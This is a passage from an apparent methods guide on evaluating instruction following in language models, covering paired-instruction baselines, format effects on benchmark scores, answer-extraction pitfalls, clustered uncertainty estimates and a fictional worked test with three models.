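where *p*ᵢ(A) is that model's success rate on article *i* with only instruction A. There is no need to estimate each of these rates precisely. The tester can run each article once with A alone and once, in a new conversation, with B alone. The share of articles on which both separate runs pass is an unbiased estimate of the baseline if the runs use random sampling, and it takes account of articles that are hard for both instructions. The tester then runs each article with both instructions and subtracts the baseline from the share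 that pass both.

If the result is clearly negative, each instruction's success rate in the joint runs shows whether the model followed one instruction less often or failed them in different responses. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measuring whether satisfying one requirement makes another more or less likely, and treats this influence as directional. But with pass-or-fail results from the same responses, if success on B is less likely when A succeeds, success on A must also be less likely when B succeeds.

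To find out which instruction displaces the other, the tester has to add and remove them. If adding B lowers A's success rate from 90% to 50%, but adding an unrelated instruction lowers it only to 85%, most of the loss is specific to B. For held-out pairs, the tester should repeat these measurements on the copy of the model that trained on those pairs, because that training may have changed the success rates for single instructions as well as how the instructions interact.

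## Testing the same requirement in different formats

A test can state a word limit in the request, in a settings field or in an earlier message, or it can ask which of four summaries meets the limit. If training on one of these formats improves results on the others, the model has probably learned something about word limits, not only how to answer one kind of prompt. Researchers make the same argument about whole benchmarks when training on one raises a model's score on another, an effect they call transfer.

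Two benchmarks may agree only because they share a format. A model that has learned to finish with a single capital letter will do better on any multiple-choice test whose scoring program looks for one, whatever the questions are about. Changing the format can also hide an ability. If a settings field reads "max length: 50", a model may reasonably interpret the number as a character limit, and its failure would not show that it misunderstands word limits.

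### Crossing requirements with formats

A tester has to vary the requirement and the format independently to separate their effects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) draws on a design published by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, in which researchers measure every concept with every method and compare the correlations.

Suppose we give 40 models four tests, which cover every combination of two requirements (a word limit and a ban on certain words) and two formats (writing a summary and choosing the compliant summary from four options). The invented correlations below show how similarly each pair of tests ranks the models.

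| | Word limit, writing | Word limit, choosing | Banned words, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit, choosing | 0.35 | | |
| Banned words, writing | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Banned words, choosing | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The two word-limit tests correlate at only 0.35, and the two banned-word tests at 0.40. Tests of different requirements in the same format correlate at 0.70 and 0.75. A model's success at writing within the word limit is therefore a better predictor of how well it avoids banned words in writing than of whether it can choose a summary of the right length. If the high and low correlations were reversed, the tests would mainly be measuring the requirements, and a tester could generalise from one format to the other with more confidence.

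The baseline is the correlation between tests that share neither requirement nor format, here 0.15 and 0.20. In practice this baseline is usually much higher, because strong models tend to do better at everything. Two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with general ability will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they have nothing else in common. Against a baseline of 0.64, a correlation of 0.70 between two word-limit tests would be weak evidence that both measure the same skill.

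Correlations also can't reveal a drop in scores that affects every model equally. If moving the limit into a settings field lowered every model's score by 30 points, the models would still rank in the same order in both formats. The tester should also compare the scores themselves, using the same articles in both formats.

Each format needs its own controls. In half of the choosing questions, the limit should be "more than 50 words", so that a model can't pass by always picking the shortest summary. The tester can also ask the model to choose the summary that mentions a river. If the model gets this right nearly every time but chooses badly on length, the multiple-choice format itself is not the problem.

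### Shared formats in existing benchmarks

Existing AI benchmarks don't test each ability in each format, so Desai and colleagues could only approximate the design. They ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose model rankings seemed to depend on output formatting.

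To compare the effects of concept and format, the researchers used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts had benchmarks in more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that must exactly match a reference answer, and free responses judged by a language model. The researchers then tested how well sharing a concept and sharing a format predict that two benchmarks will rank the models similarly. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

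The choice of judge seems to explain much of this. When Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used a language-model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the free-response refusal benchmarks. Similarly, gender and race scores from the same bias benchmark agreed more closely than gender scores from different bias benchmarks.

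These correlations do not show that format matters twice as much as ability. The concept labels are broad, and two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because they measure different, equally valid kinds of reasoning. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and add that weak correlations may reflect the nature of a concept rather than poor measurement. They also did not control for general ability. If strong models do well on both reasoning and comprehension, benchmarks for the two will correlate highly, and benchmarks for the same concept will appear to correlate only slightly more.

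Format and concept may also overlap in these data. If most of the benchmarks with a language-model judge test refusal, the apparent effect of the judge could partly reflect a difference between refusing requests and solving problems. Instruction following was not one of the capability concepts, so the study is only indirect evidence about it. The study is still a good reason to vary the scoring method as well as the prompt when testing whether an ability transfers.

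### When a new format hides the answer

A tester can isolate a format effect by keeping the question the same and changing only how the model has to answer. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 open instruction-tuned models the MMLU exam questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told the models to reply with the label alone. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

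The models had the same knowledge of biology whether the options had numbers or letters, but Lim and Lim counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the label. "B. Kidney" would fail even if B was right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, 98.8% of the responses were permitted labels when the options had numbers, compared with 51.2% when they had letters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39.4% with numbers and 8.4% with letters, but only 15.0% of its responses to the lettered questions were permitted labels, so the other 85% counted as wrong even if they indicated the right option.

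Many of the rejected responses were numbers instead of letters. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, the count of models that gave an acceptable label more than 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13. "2" clearly names the second option, so the strict score is too low as a measure of biology knowledge. But "2" does break the instruction "respond with only the letter", so a test of that instruction should fail it. Each response therefore needs two scores, one for whether it identifies the correct option and one for whether it has the requested form.

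Lim and Lim overgeneralize when they conclude that instruction tuning leaves models unable to follow even very simple instructions reliably. Some models were hardly affected. The accuracy of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model stayed between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three kinds of label. The study tested only compressed versions of older open models. In another experiment, the options had labels but no text, and the models were supposed to pick one anyway. A model that replied that the options were missing would have failed, though many people would give the same response.

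The format can also affect whether a model retrieves a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve the same facts in six question formats during pretraining. When the model could already retrieve a fact in one format, it often still could not retrieve it in another by the expected time. The share of such facts it could retrieve on time ranged from 31.9% for sentence completion to 72.3% for multiple choice, although guessing may raise the second figure. Similarly, a model that fails to choose the right summary may have learned to apply word limits only when writing.

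### One set of outputs, several scores

Rigid scoring can make a model look sensitive to paraphrases, and it can also make training look more useful than it was. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this in models that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Researchers had reported that such models also improve on general multiple-choice exams, and took this as a sign that the training transferred.

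In one multiple-choice question, the model must choose the average speed of a runner who covers 100 metres. Before reinforcement learning, the base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, the command that mathematics datasets use to mark a final answer. Both were right, but an answer extractor that reads only the box finds no answer in the base model's response and marks it wrong.

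Lyu gave the two models up to 500 questions from each benchmark and saved their outputs. An extractor copied from public code scored the outputs first. A fixed extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in the box or in the text, then scored the same outputs. If *A* is accuracy, the two gains are

reported gain = *A*(trained model, public extractor) − *A*(base model, public extractor)

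fixed gain = *A*(trained model, fixed extractor) − *A*(base model, fixed extractor)

and the difference between them is the format gain. Over 46 comparisons, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed gain was 4.0. About 82% of the apparent improvement therefore came from where the models wrote their answers. Among the outputs with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'.

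The choice of extractor could even reverse the result. The table shows the gain from Qwen2.5-7B to its trained successor on 500 school science questions, calculated with different extractors from the same outputs.

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 |
| In the box or after a clearly stated answer (Lyu's fixed extractor) | +9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 |
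| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor also missed some of the base model's answers on these questions, so even 9.8 points is probably too high. However, when language models were used to read a sample of the full responses from all four pairs, about a tenth turned out to contain an answer that the fixed extractor had missed. These answers were more often correct for the trained models. Scoring with these readings gave a format share of 77% instead of 82%.

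Lyu's 82% figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which favours cases where the public extractor had exaggerated the improvement. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. Lyu also applied some extractors to benchmarks where the extractors' developers don't use them, so the result doesn't estimate how far any published score is inflated.

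The effect was almost absent in a larger pair. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its trained successor, only 2.1% of the reported gain was format gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already used the box when asked, and the trained model rarely used it when not asked, so training did little to change where the answers appeared. This pair differed from the others in training method as well as size, so the cause of the smaller effect is uncertain. Because the share of format gain varies between pairs of models, testers have to measure it for each pair.

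One of Lyu's two prompts explicitly asked for the letter in a box. With that prompt, the base model failed to follow an instruction when it answered "The correct answer is B". The format gain, which still made up 79% of the total, was therefore partly a gain in compliance. It is not evidence that the models had become better at science, and it is not strong evidence that they understood formatting instructions in general. FIREBENCH found that a model can use this familiar box and still fail with square brackets.

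The same problem can arise when the requested output is data instead of text. A model that has to call a software tool may choose the right function and arguments but label the function "function_name" when the scorer accepts only "name". Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, tested advice that another model had distilled from successful attempts at such tasks. Adding this advice to the prompt raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 11.3 points, but by only 3.7 when the scorer accepted equivalent labels. The score of a 14-billion-parameter version fell by 11.7 points under the original scoring and by 1.0 when equivalent labels were accepted. Some losses remained, so mismatched labels were not the only cause.

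Chen and colleagues also tried a short prompt that described the output format and gave no advice about the task. In several important comparisons, this prompt worked at least as well as the full advice. Testers can use the same control when they move a word limit into a settings field. If a prompt that explains the field but leaves out the limit raises the score just as much, the improvement can't come from following the limit.

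### Base models that seem to beat tuned ones

Format problems also make it hard to judge what instruction tuning has achieved. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the tuned version of Kimi-K2 scored about 31 points below its pretrained version when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight examples, the tuned version scored 95.8%, only about 2 points below the pretrained version.

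Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns instead of reasoning. But a model that solves nearly all of these problems after seeing eight examples probably knew the arithmetic already. The examples also show how to lay out a solution and state the final answer, so failures of format or answer extraction could account for much of the gap.

The researchers also used different decoding methods for the two kinds of model. For the pretrained models, they started each attempt with a different likely first token and then always chose the most probable next token, while for the tuned models they drew repeated random samples. Twenty attempts that begin differently may cover more approaches than twenty samples from a model that nearly always begins the same way. Running both methods on both kinds of model would show how much of the gap came from decoding.

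Their comparison of scoring programs gives clearer evidence that answer format affects scores. On 500 harder mathematics problems, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below the pretrained version under the standard program, but 0.8 points below under a program that recognised more ways of writing the same mathematical expression.

On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, most of the pretrained models did better than their tuned versions. Munjal and colleagues cite this as evidence that the benefits of tuning don't always transfer. The largest gaps need checking, because two unrelated pretrained models with 3 billion parameters have identical published scores in six of the seven categories. At least one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

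### Giving every model practice with the format

If some models are more familiar with a format than others, the tester can fine-tune them all on the same relevant data before the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed this after comparing 56 pretrained models. With the same pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data. They found much the same in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

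Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had been trained on the type of task, which they distinguish from having seen the test questions. To check this, they changed the format of other benchmarks. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, normally use a cloze format, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format, but a large advantage appeared when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice. Converting MMLU from multiple choice to the cloze format removed the newer models' advantage on that benchmark.

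This is stronger evidence about format than the fine-tuning result, because the questions stayed the same. The fine-tuning data for GSM8K included about 600,000 mathematics examples, which could have taught the older models mathematics as well as how to present an answer. These models are now out of date, but developers still include instructions and exam-style questions in pretraining, so the confound remains.

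A newer method needs much less data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, first trained each model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, rewarding the answer the model gave most often. In published results, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model on mathematics. After this training, the gap nearly vanished. Versions trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

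Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. But the base model's practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have taught more than the format. The base model could have caught up because its training was now similar to that of the models it was compared with. Scores were almost as high on questions left out of the practice as on the practised ones, which makes memorisation unlikely, but the improvement could still have come from learning the format or from getting better at mathematics.

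Instruction following includes responding sensibly to an unfamiliar format. If a model practises the exact combination of requirement and format before the test, the test will measure less of this ability. One solution is to teach the model the format with a different requirement.

| | Limit or ban stated in a sentence | Limit or ban stated in a settings field |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Training | Test only |
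| Banned words | Training | Training |

The training examples for this model include word limits and settings fields, but never a word limit in a settings field. The tester trains a second copy on all four combinations, with the same total number of examples. If both copies follow the word limit in the settings field equally well, the first has transferred what it learned about word limits to another format. If the first does worse, it has learned the limit partly as a response to a particular kind of prompt.

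### Gains that format alone does not explain

Training can improve instruction following in formats that were not in the training data. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 detailed requests, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. Another language model judged whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the share it met. Every training conversation had a single request and a single response. The table shows the results on two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which both include longer conversations.

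| Benchmark and part | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single request | 34.1 | 40.1 | 9 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions carried over from earlier turns | 28.8 | 35.9 | 10 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions in the system prompt | 22.5 | 34.9 | 16 |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12 |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 | 29 |
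| MultiChallenge, staying consistent with earlier answers | 33.5 | 44.0 | 16 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 | 17 |

The model gained least on AdvancedIF's single requests, even after allowing for how much room it had to improve. These requests are closest to the training format, so the model should have gained most on them if it had only become used to that format. Mehta and colleagues think that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over several, but they have not tested this explanation.

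The scoring method changed less than the conversations did. Language models judged responses during training and on both outside benchmarks, although the benchmarks used their own judging procedures. A model could improve its scores on all three by learning to write in a style that such judges rate highly. Mehta and colleagues looked for signs of this in a sample of responses and found no systematic loss of quality. Testing the original and trained models on IFBench, whose verifiers are unaffected by style, would be a stronger check.

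It would also help to compare the model with a copy that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. Wei, Su and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, and its IFEval score rose by 6.5 points, so part of a gain of 8 or 10 points might not depend on the content of the training requests. The Surge AI results come from one training run, and all four researchers work for the company, which sells training data. Even so, the pattern across the different parts of the benchmarks is hard to attribute to familiarity with a format.

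*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested for format learning more directly. Models had to write a procedure with a given number of steps, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. A language-model judge checked whether any error or omission would prevent the procedure from working. Reinforcement learning with this judge raised three models' scores by 10 to 13 points, and the gains remained when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the judges.

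Response length was a serious confound. Without a reward for staying near the length of a reference procedure, the trained models wrote responses 34% to 53% longer than the reference. Their scores also rose substantially, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the extra length, so they kept the length reward in the main experiments. Other tests that use a language model as judge should also report response lengths before and after training, so that readers can check for this effect.

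They then applied the same training to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. They reasoned that if the gain came mostly from learning a format, an early version should learn it about as well as a late one. The gain from reinforcement learning was 3.6 points for a version 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points for the final version.

A gain that grows with ability doesn't by itself rule out a format effect. Suppose bad formatting causes half of a model's correct procedures to be marked wrong. Fixing it would raise a weak model's score from 5% to 10% and a strong model's from 20% to 40%, so the stronger model would gain more even if the training taught only format. But each version had already had supervised training on correctly formatted procedures before reinforcement learning began. In separate pretraining runs, errors such as a wrong number of steps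 or repeated steps also levelled off early, while the judge's scores kept rising. Formatting therefore probably doesn't account for most of the gain.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether models could score well by memorising the web pages the procedures came from. Showing Olmo 3 7B the source pages ten times made it much better at predicting their text but raised its score on the procedures only from 14.0% to 16.5%. The models trained by reinforcement learning changed little on 12 other benchmarks, with average gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points. Their improvement at writing procedures therefore seems real but fairly specific. Someone who saw only the higher score on the original benchmark could easily have expected broader gains.

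## A complete test worked through with numbers

One test can combine rewording, reversal, pairing and changes of format. This example uses two requirements, "exactly three paragraphs" and "no commas", and three models, A, B and C. The models and all their results are fictional.

The tester writes 40 tasks, such as explaining how a canal lock works or how to repot a plant, and gives each task to the model under four conditions.

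| Condition | What the instruction requires |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs only | exactly three paragraphs |
| Commas only | no commas |
| Both | exactly three paragraphs and no commas |
| Reversed | exactly three paragraphs and at least one comma in every sentence |

The reversed instruction asks for a comma in every sentence, which is unusual enough that a model that ignored the instruction would be unlikely to pass. If it asked only for "some commas", such a model would pass, because ordinary prose nearly always has some.

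Each condition has five wordings that require the same outputs. One wording uses the mark "," instead of the word "comma", in case a model reacts only to the word.

The test also uses three formats. In the first, the instruction is a sentence in the request. In the second, it appears in settings fields above the request. In the third, the model chooses one of four finished texts instead of writing its own. Each text has either three or four paragraphs, and either no commas or a comma in every sentence. Only one text is correct under "both" and one under "reversed", so a random guess is right 25% of the time. When there is a single requirement, two texts are correct, so a guess is right half the time.

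Forty tasks, five wordings, four conditions and three formats make 2,400 outputs per model, or 200 for each combination of condition and format.

The tester sets the scoring rules before running anything, for example that a title counts as a paragraph and that the comma in "1,000" counts as a comma. People then score a sample of outputs to check the verifiers, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Anand and Chattaraj (2026) changed 8.0% of their verdicts after a pilot audit in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, their three-model study of conflicts between instructions. A later comparison with about 500 human labels exposed a bug in one verifier.

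Another 320 outputs per model serve as controls:

- The model does each task once with no requirement, which shows how often it would comply by accident (40 outputs).
- It answers one wording of the "both" request five times per task, which shows how much results vary by chance (200 outputs).
- A settings field tells it to begin with the word "Notes", which shows whether it obeys settings fields at all (40 outputs).
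- A multiple-choice question asks which of four texts mentions a river, which shows whether it can handle that format (40 outputs).

### How much 200 outputs can show

The 200 outputs for each combination come from only 40 tasks. If a model struggles to explain canal locks without commas, it will probably struggle with all five wordings of that request, so the fifth result adds little to the other four. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes a standard correction from survey research called the design effect. With *k* outputs per task and a correlation of ρ between them,

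design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 200 outputs carry as much information as 200 / 3.4, or about 59, independent ones. For a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 59) = 0.102

or about 10 percentage points either way. A tester who treated all 200 outputs as independent would report a margin of 5.5 points.

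The next table shows what other designs would achieve with the same correlation and success rate.

| Tasks | Wordings per task | Outputs | Equivalent independent outputs | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 59 | ±10.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 65 | ±9.8 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 118 | ±7.2 |
| 167 | 5 | 835 | 246 | ±5.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | ±5.5 |

Adding more wordings per task soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number of wordings, 40 tasks would provide no more information than about 67 independent outputs (40 / 0.6). Using 200 tasks with one wording each gives a much smaller margin of error for the same number of outputs, but it can't show whether rewording changes the result on a given task.

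Spending most of the budget on repeated runs of the same prompt is also inefficient. In simulations with MMLU questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that spending two thirds of the budget on repeats gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then wordings.

The correlation of 0.6 is a planning assumption, and the tester should replace it with the measured value after the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for MGSM, a benchmark that asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Allowing for the shared questions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question in different languages. Paraphrases in one language should agree more closely than translations, so 0.6 seems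 reasonably cautious.

Even a lower correlation can greatly reduce the effective size of a large sample. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, also analysed 2,400 outputs, with 20 per prompt. The correlation between outputs from the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 outputs provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

### Resampling whole tasks

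The tester can calculate an interval without knowing the correlation. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all 60 outputs for every task it draws. It recalculates the scores, repeats the draw and recalculation thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling single outputs would treat the five wordings as unrelated and make the interval too narrow. Anand and Chattaraj show how much this can matter. They tested whether rewriting a long list of instructions helped models follow it, and used each list with ten user requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting lowered compliance by 1.2 points. Treating every response as independent made this drop look significant (p = 0.03), but resampling whole lists gave p = 0.49.

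Keeping each task intact also makes comparisons between conditions more precise, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores. If a task's results in two conditions correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between two success rates near 80% is about 10 points. Using separate tasks for each condition would increase it to 14.5 points.

Forty tasks is fairly few for these methods. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that cluster-adjusted standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and here each task is a cluster. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found in simulations that ordinary and cluster-adjusted intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks.

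When each cluster has only a few outputs, a tester can probably improve the intervals by adding one made-up cluster, containing a success and a failure, before resampling. In Anglin's simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time with about three outputs per cluster, but only 91.7% of the time with about 30 per cluster and 20 clusters. A tester with many more wordings should therefore also resample the outputs within each task.

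The interval describes how the model would do on similar tasks with these five wordings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population they represent. The interval for the larger population is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions the tester picked.

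Some published intervals leave this out. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When *Hidden Measurement Error* recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

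### Predictions before the results

With 40 tasks, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points between two conditions, if we again assume success rates near 80% and a correlation of 0.5. It would often miss a 5-point difference. The tester therefore defines a large drop as one of at least 20 points, with an interval that excludes zero. The tester concludes that there is no large drop only if the whole interval lies below 20 points. Any other result is inconclusive.

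The tester writes down these rules and the following verdicts before seeing any results.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model often fails single requirements in an ordinary request | Cannot tell, because failures elsewhere may have the same cause |
| It follows "no commas", but most of its reversed outputs contain no commas | Template matching on the comma requirement |
| It repeatedly fails with one valid wording but not the others | It depends on particular wordings |
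| Joint success is at least 20 points below the independence baseline | Trouble combining; evidence of template matching only if training on the pair removes it |
| There is a large drop in a new format, but the control for that format succeeds | It depends on the familiar format |
| There is a large drop in a new format, and the control fails too | Cannot tell |
| It follows both the original and the reversed instruction, with no large drop from rewording, combining or changing the format | Evidence against template matching on commas |
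| An interval includes both zero and a 20-point drop | Cannot tell without more tasks |

The reversal rule counts outputs with no commas because a low pass rate alone would be ambiguous. A model that understood the reversed instruction might still miss a comma in one sentence, but it would be unlikely to leave out every comma.

Anand and Chattaraj's study shows why predictions need to be precise. They predicted before the experiment that at least 15% of instruction pairs would conflict. They found conflicts in about 12% of the pairs that a response could satisfy, or 17.7% if they included the logically impossible pairs. The published prediction doesn't specify which pairs count, so whether it was right depends on whether the impossible pairs are included.

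Fixing the comparisons in advance also limits how many opportunities a tester has to find a difference by chance. If one drop is enough to conclude that a model is matching templates, the tester should correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

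### Three models and their verdicts

Each percentage in this invented table comes from 200 outputs.

| Format and condition | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Model C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, paragraphs only | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| Request, commas only | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| Request, both | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Request, reversed | 87 | 6 | 86 |
| Settings, paragraphs only | 94 | 92 | 16 |
| Settings, commas only | 90 | 91 | 5 |
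| Settings, both | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| Settings, reversed | 84 | 5 | 1 |
| Choosing, paragraphs only | 97 | 94 | 52 |
| Choosing, commas only | 95 | 92 | 49 |
| Choosing, both | 93 | 88 | 27 |
| Choosing, reversed | 92 | 7 | 24 |

**Model A** follows the comma requirement in both directions and in every format. Moving the "both" instruction into settings fields lowers its score by 3 points, with an interval from a 6-point gain to a 12-point drop, so the test rules out a large drop. In ordinary requests, it meets the two requirements 96% and 92% of the time when each is given alone, which predicts that it will meet both about 88% of the time (0.96 × 0.92). It meets both 89% of the time. It passes all five wordings on 31 tasks and all five repeats of one wording on 32, so there is no sign that rewording matters. These results are evidence against template matching on commas.

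This doesn't show that model A can combine instructions in a new way, because its developer may have trained it on this pair.

**Model B** looks as good as model A until the instruction is reversed to ask for a comma in every sentence. In ordinary requests, 91% of its outputs under the reversed instruction contain no commas at all. The difficulty of putting a comma in every sentence doesn't explain this, because the model used commas in 38 of the 40 tasks with no comma requirement. The same thing happens when the prompt shows the mark without naming it, so the word "comma" can't be the only cue. The verdict is template matching, since the model treats almost any instruction about commas as a ban.

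**Model C** follows both the original and reversed instructions in ordinary requests, but fails in the other formats. When given no requirement, it wrote exactly three paragraphs for 6 of the 40 tasks (15%) and used no commas for 2 (5%). Its scores with settings fields are almost the same, so the fields seem to have no effect. When choosing between texts, it does about as well as guessing.

In the controls, Model C began with "Notes" only once in 40 attempts and picked the text about a river 11 times in 40, which is also close to guessing. It may not treat settings fields as instructions at all, and it may be unable to handle the multiple-choice format. The verdict on whether its understanding of these requirements carries over to new formats is therefore "cannot tell".

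The tester could add a sentence to those prompts explaining that the settings are binding, then run them again. If model C then obeyed the "Notes" field but still ignored the comma field, the verdict would change to dependence on a familiar format. A developer who needs the settings fields to work already has enough evidence to avoid model C in its current form.

The verdict on the paragraph requirement is also "cannot tell" for all three models, because the test never reversed that requirement. A model that wrote three paragraphs whenever a prompt mentioned paragraphs could get the same scores as model A. Adding a condition that asks for exactly four paragraphs and no commas would fix this. The new condition would require 600 more outputs per model, and the four finished texts already include a correct answer to it.

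### What a published report must disclose

A single average would hide most of these findings. Across all 2,400 outputs, model A scores 91%, model B 70% and model C 45%. Model B ranks well above model C, although only model C follows the reversed instruction in an ordinary request. The report should therefore give the score for every combination of condition and format. Readers also need:

- the prompts and wordings, how the tester chose the tasks, and the code of the verifiers, with the results of the human check;
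- the exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and any limit on output length;
- what the tester knows about whether training included these requirements, wordings, pairs and formats;
- the dated predictions and every later change to the test, with the reason for it;
- the number of tasks as well as outputs, the correlation between wordings, and what the program resampled to calculate the intervals;
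- the control results and a count of refusals, cut-off responses and exclusions, with examples of each kind of failure.

Excluding one wording can change the result substantially. *Hidden Measurement Error* left out one of its five MMLU wordings because that wording didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. With the other four, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including the fifth and counting its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. Excluding a faulty wording is reasonable, but readers can judge the decision only if they know about it.

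*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. It recommends keeping some test items private to limit contamination and notes that withholding only a few gives little protection.

The tester could publish 10 of the 40 tasks with their full outputs and release only the pass-or-fail results for the other 30. Readers could then recalculate every interval, but they couldn't check whether the verifiers scored the 30 private tasks correctly. An independent evaluator should therefore have access to the outputs for those tasks.
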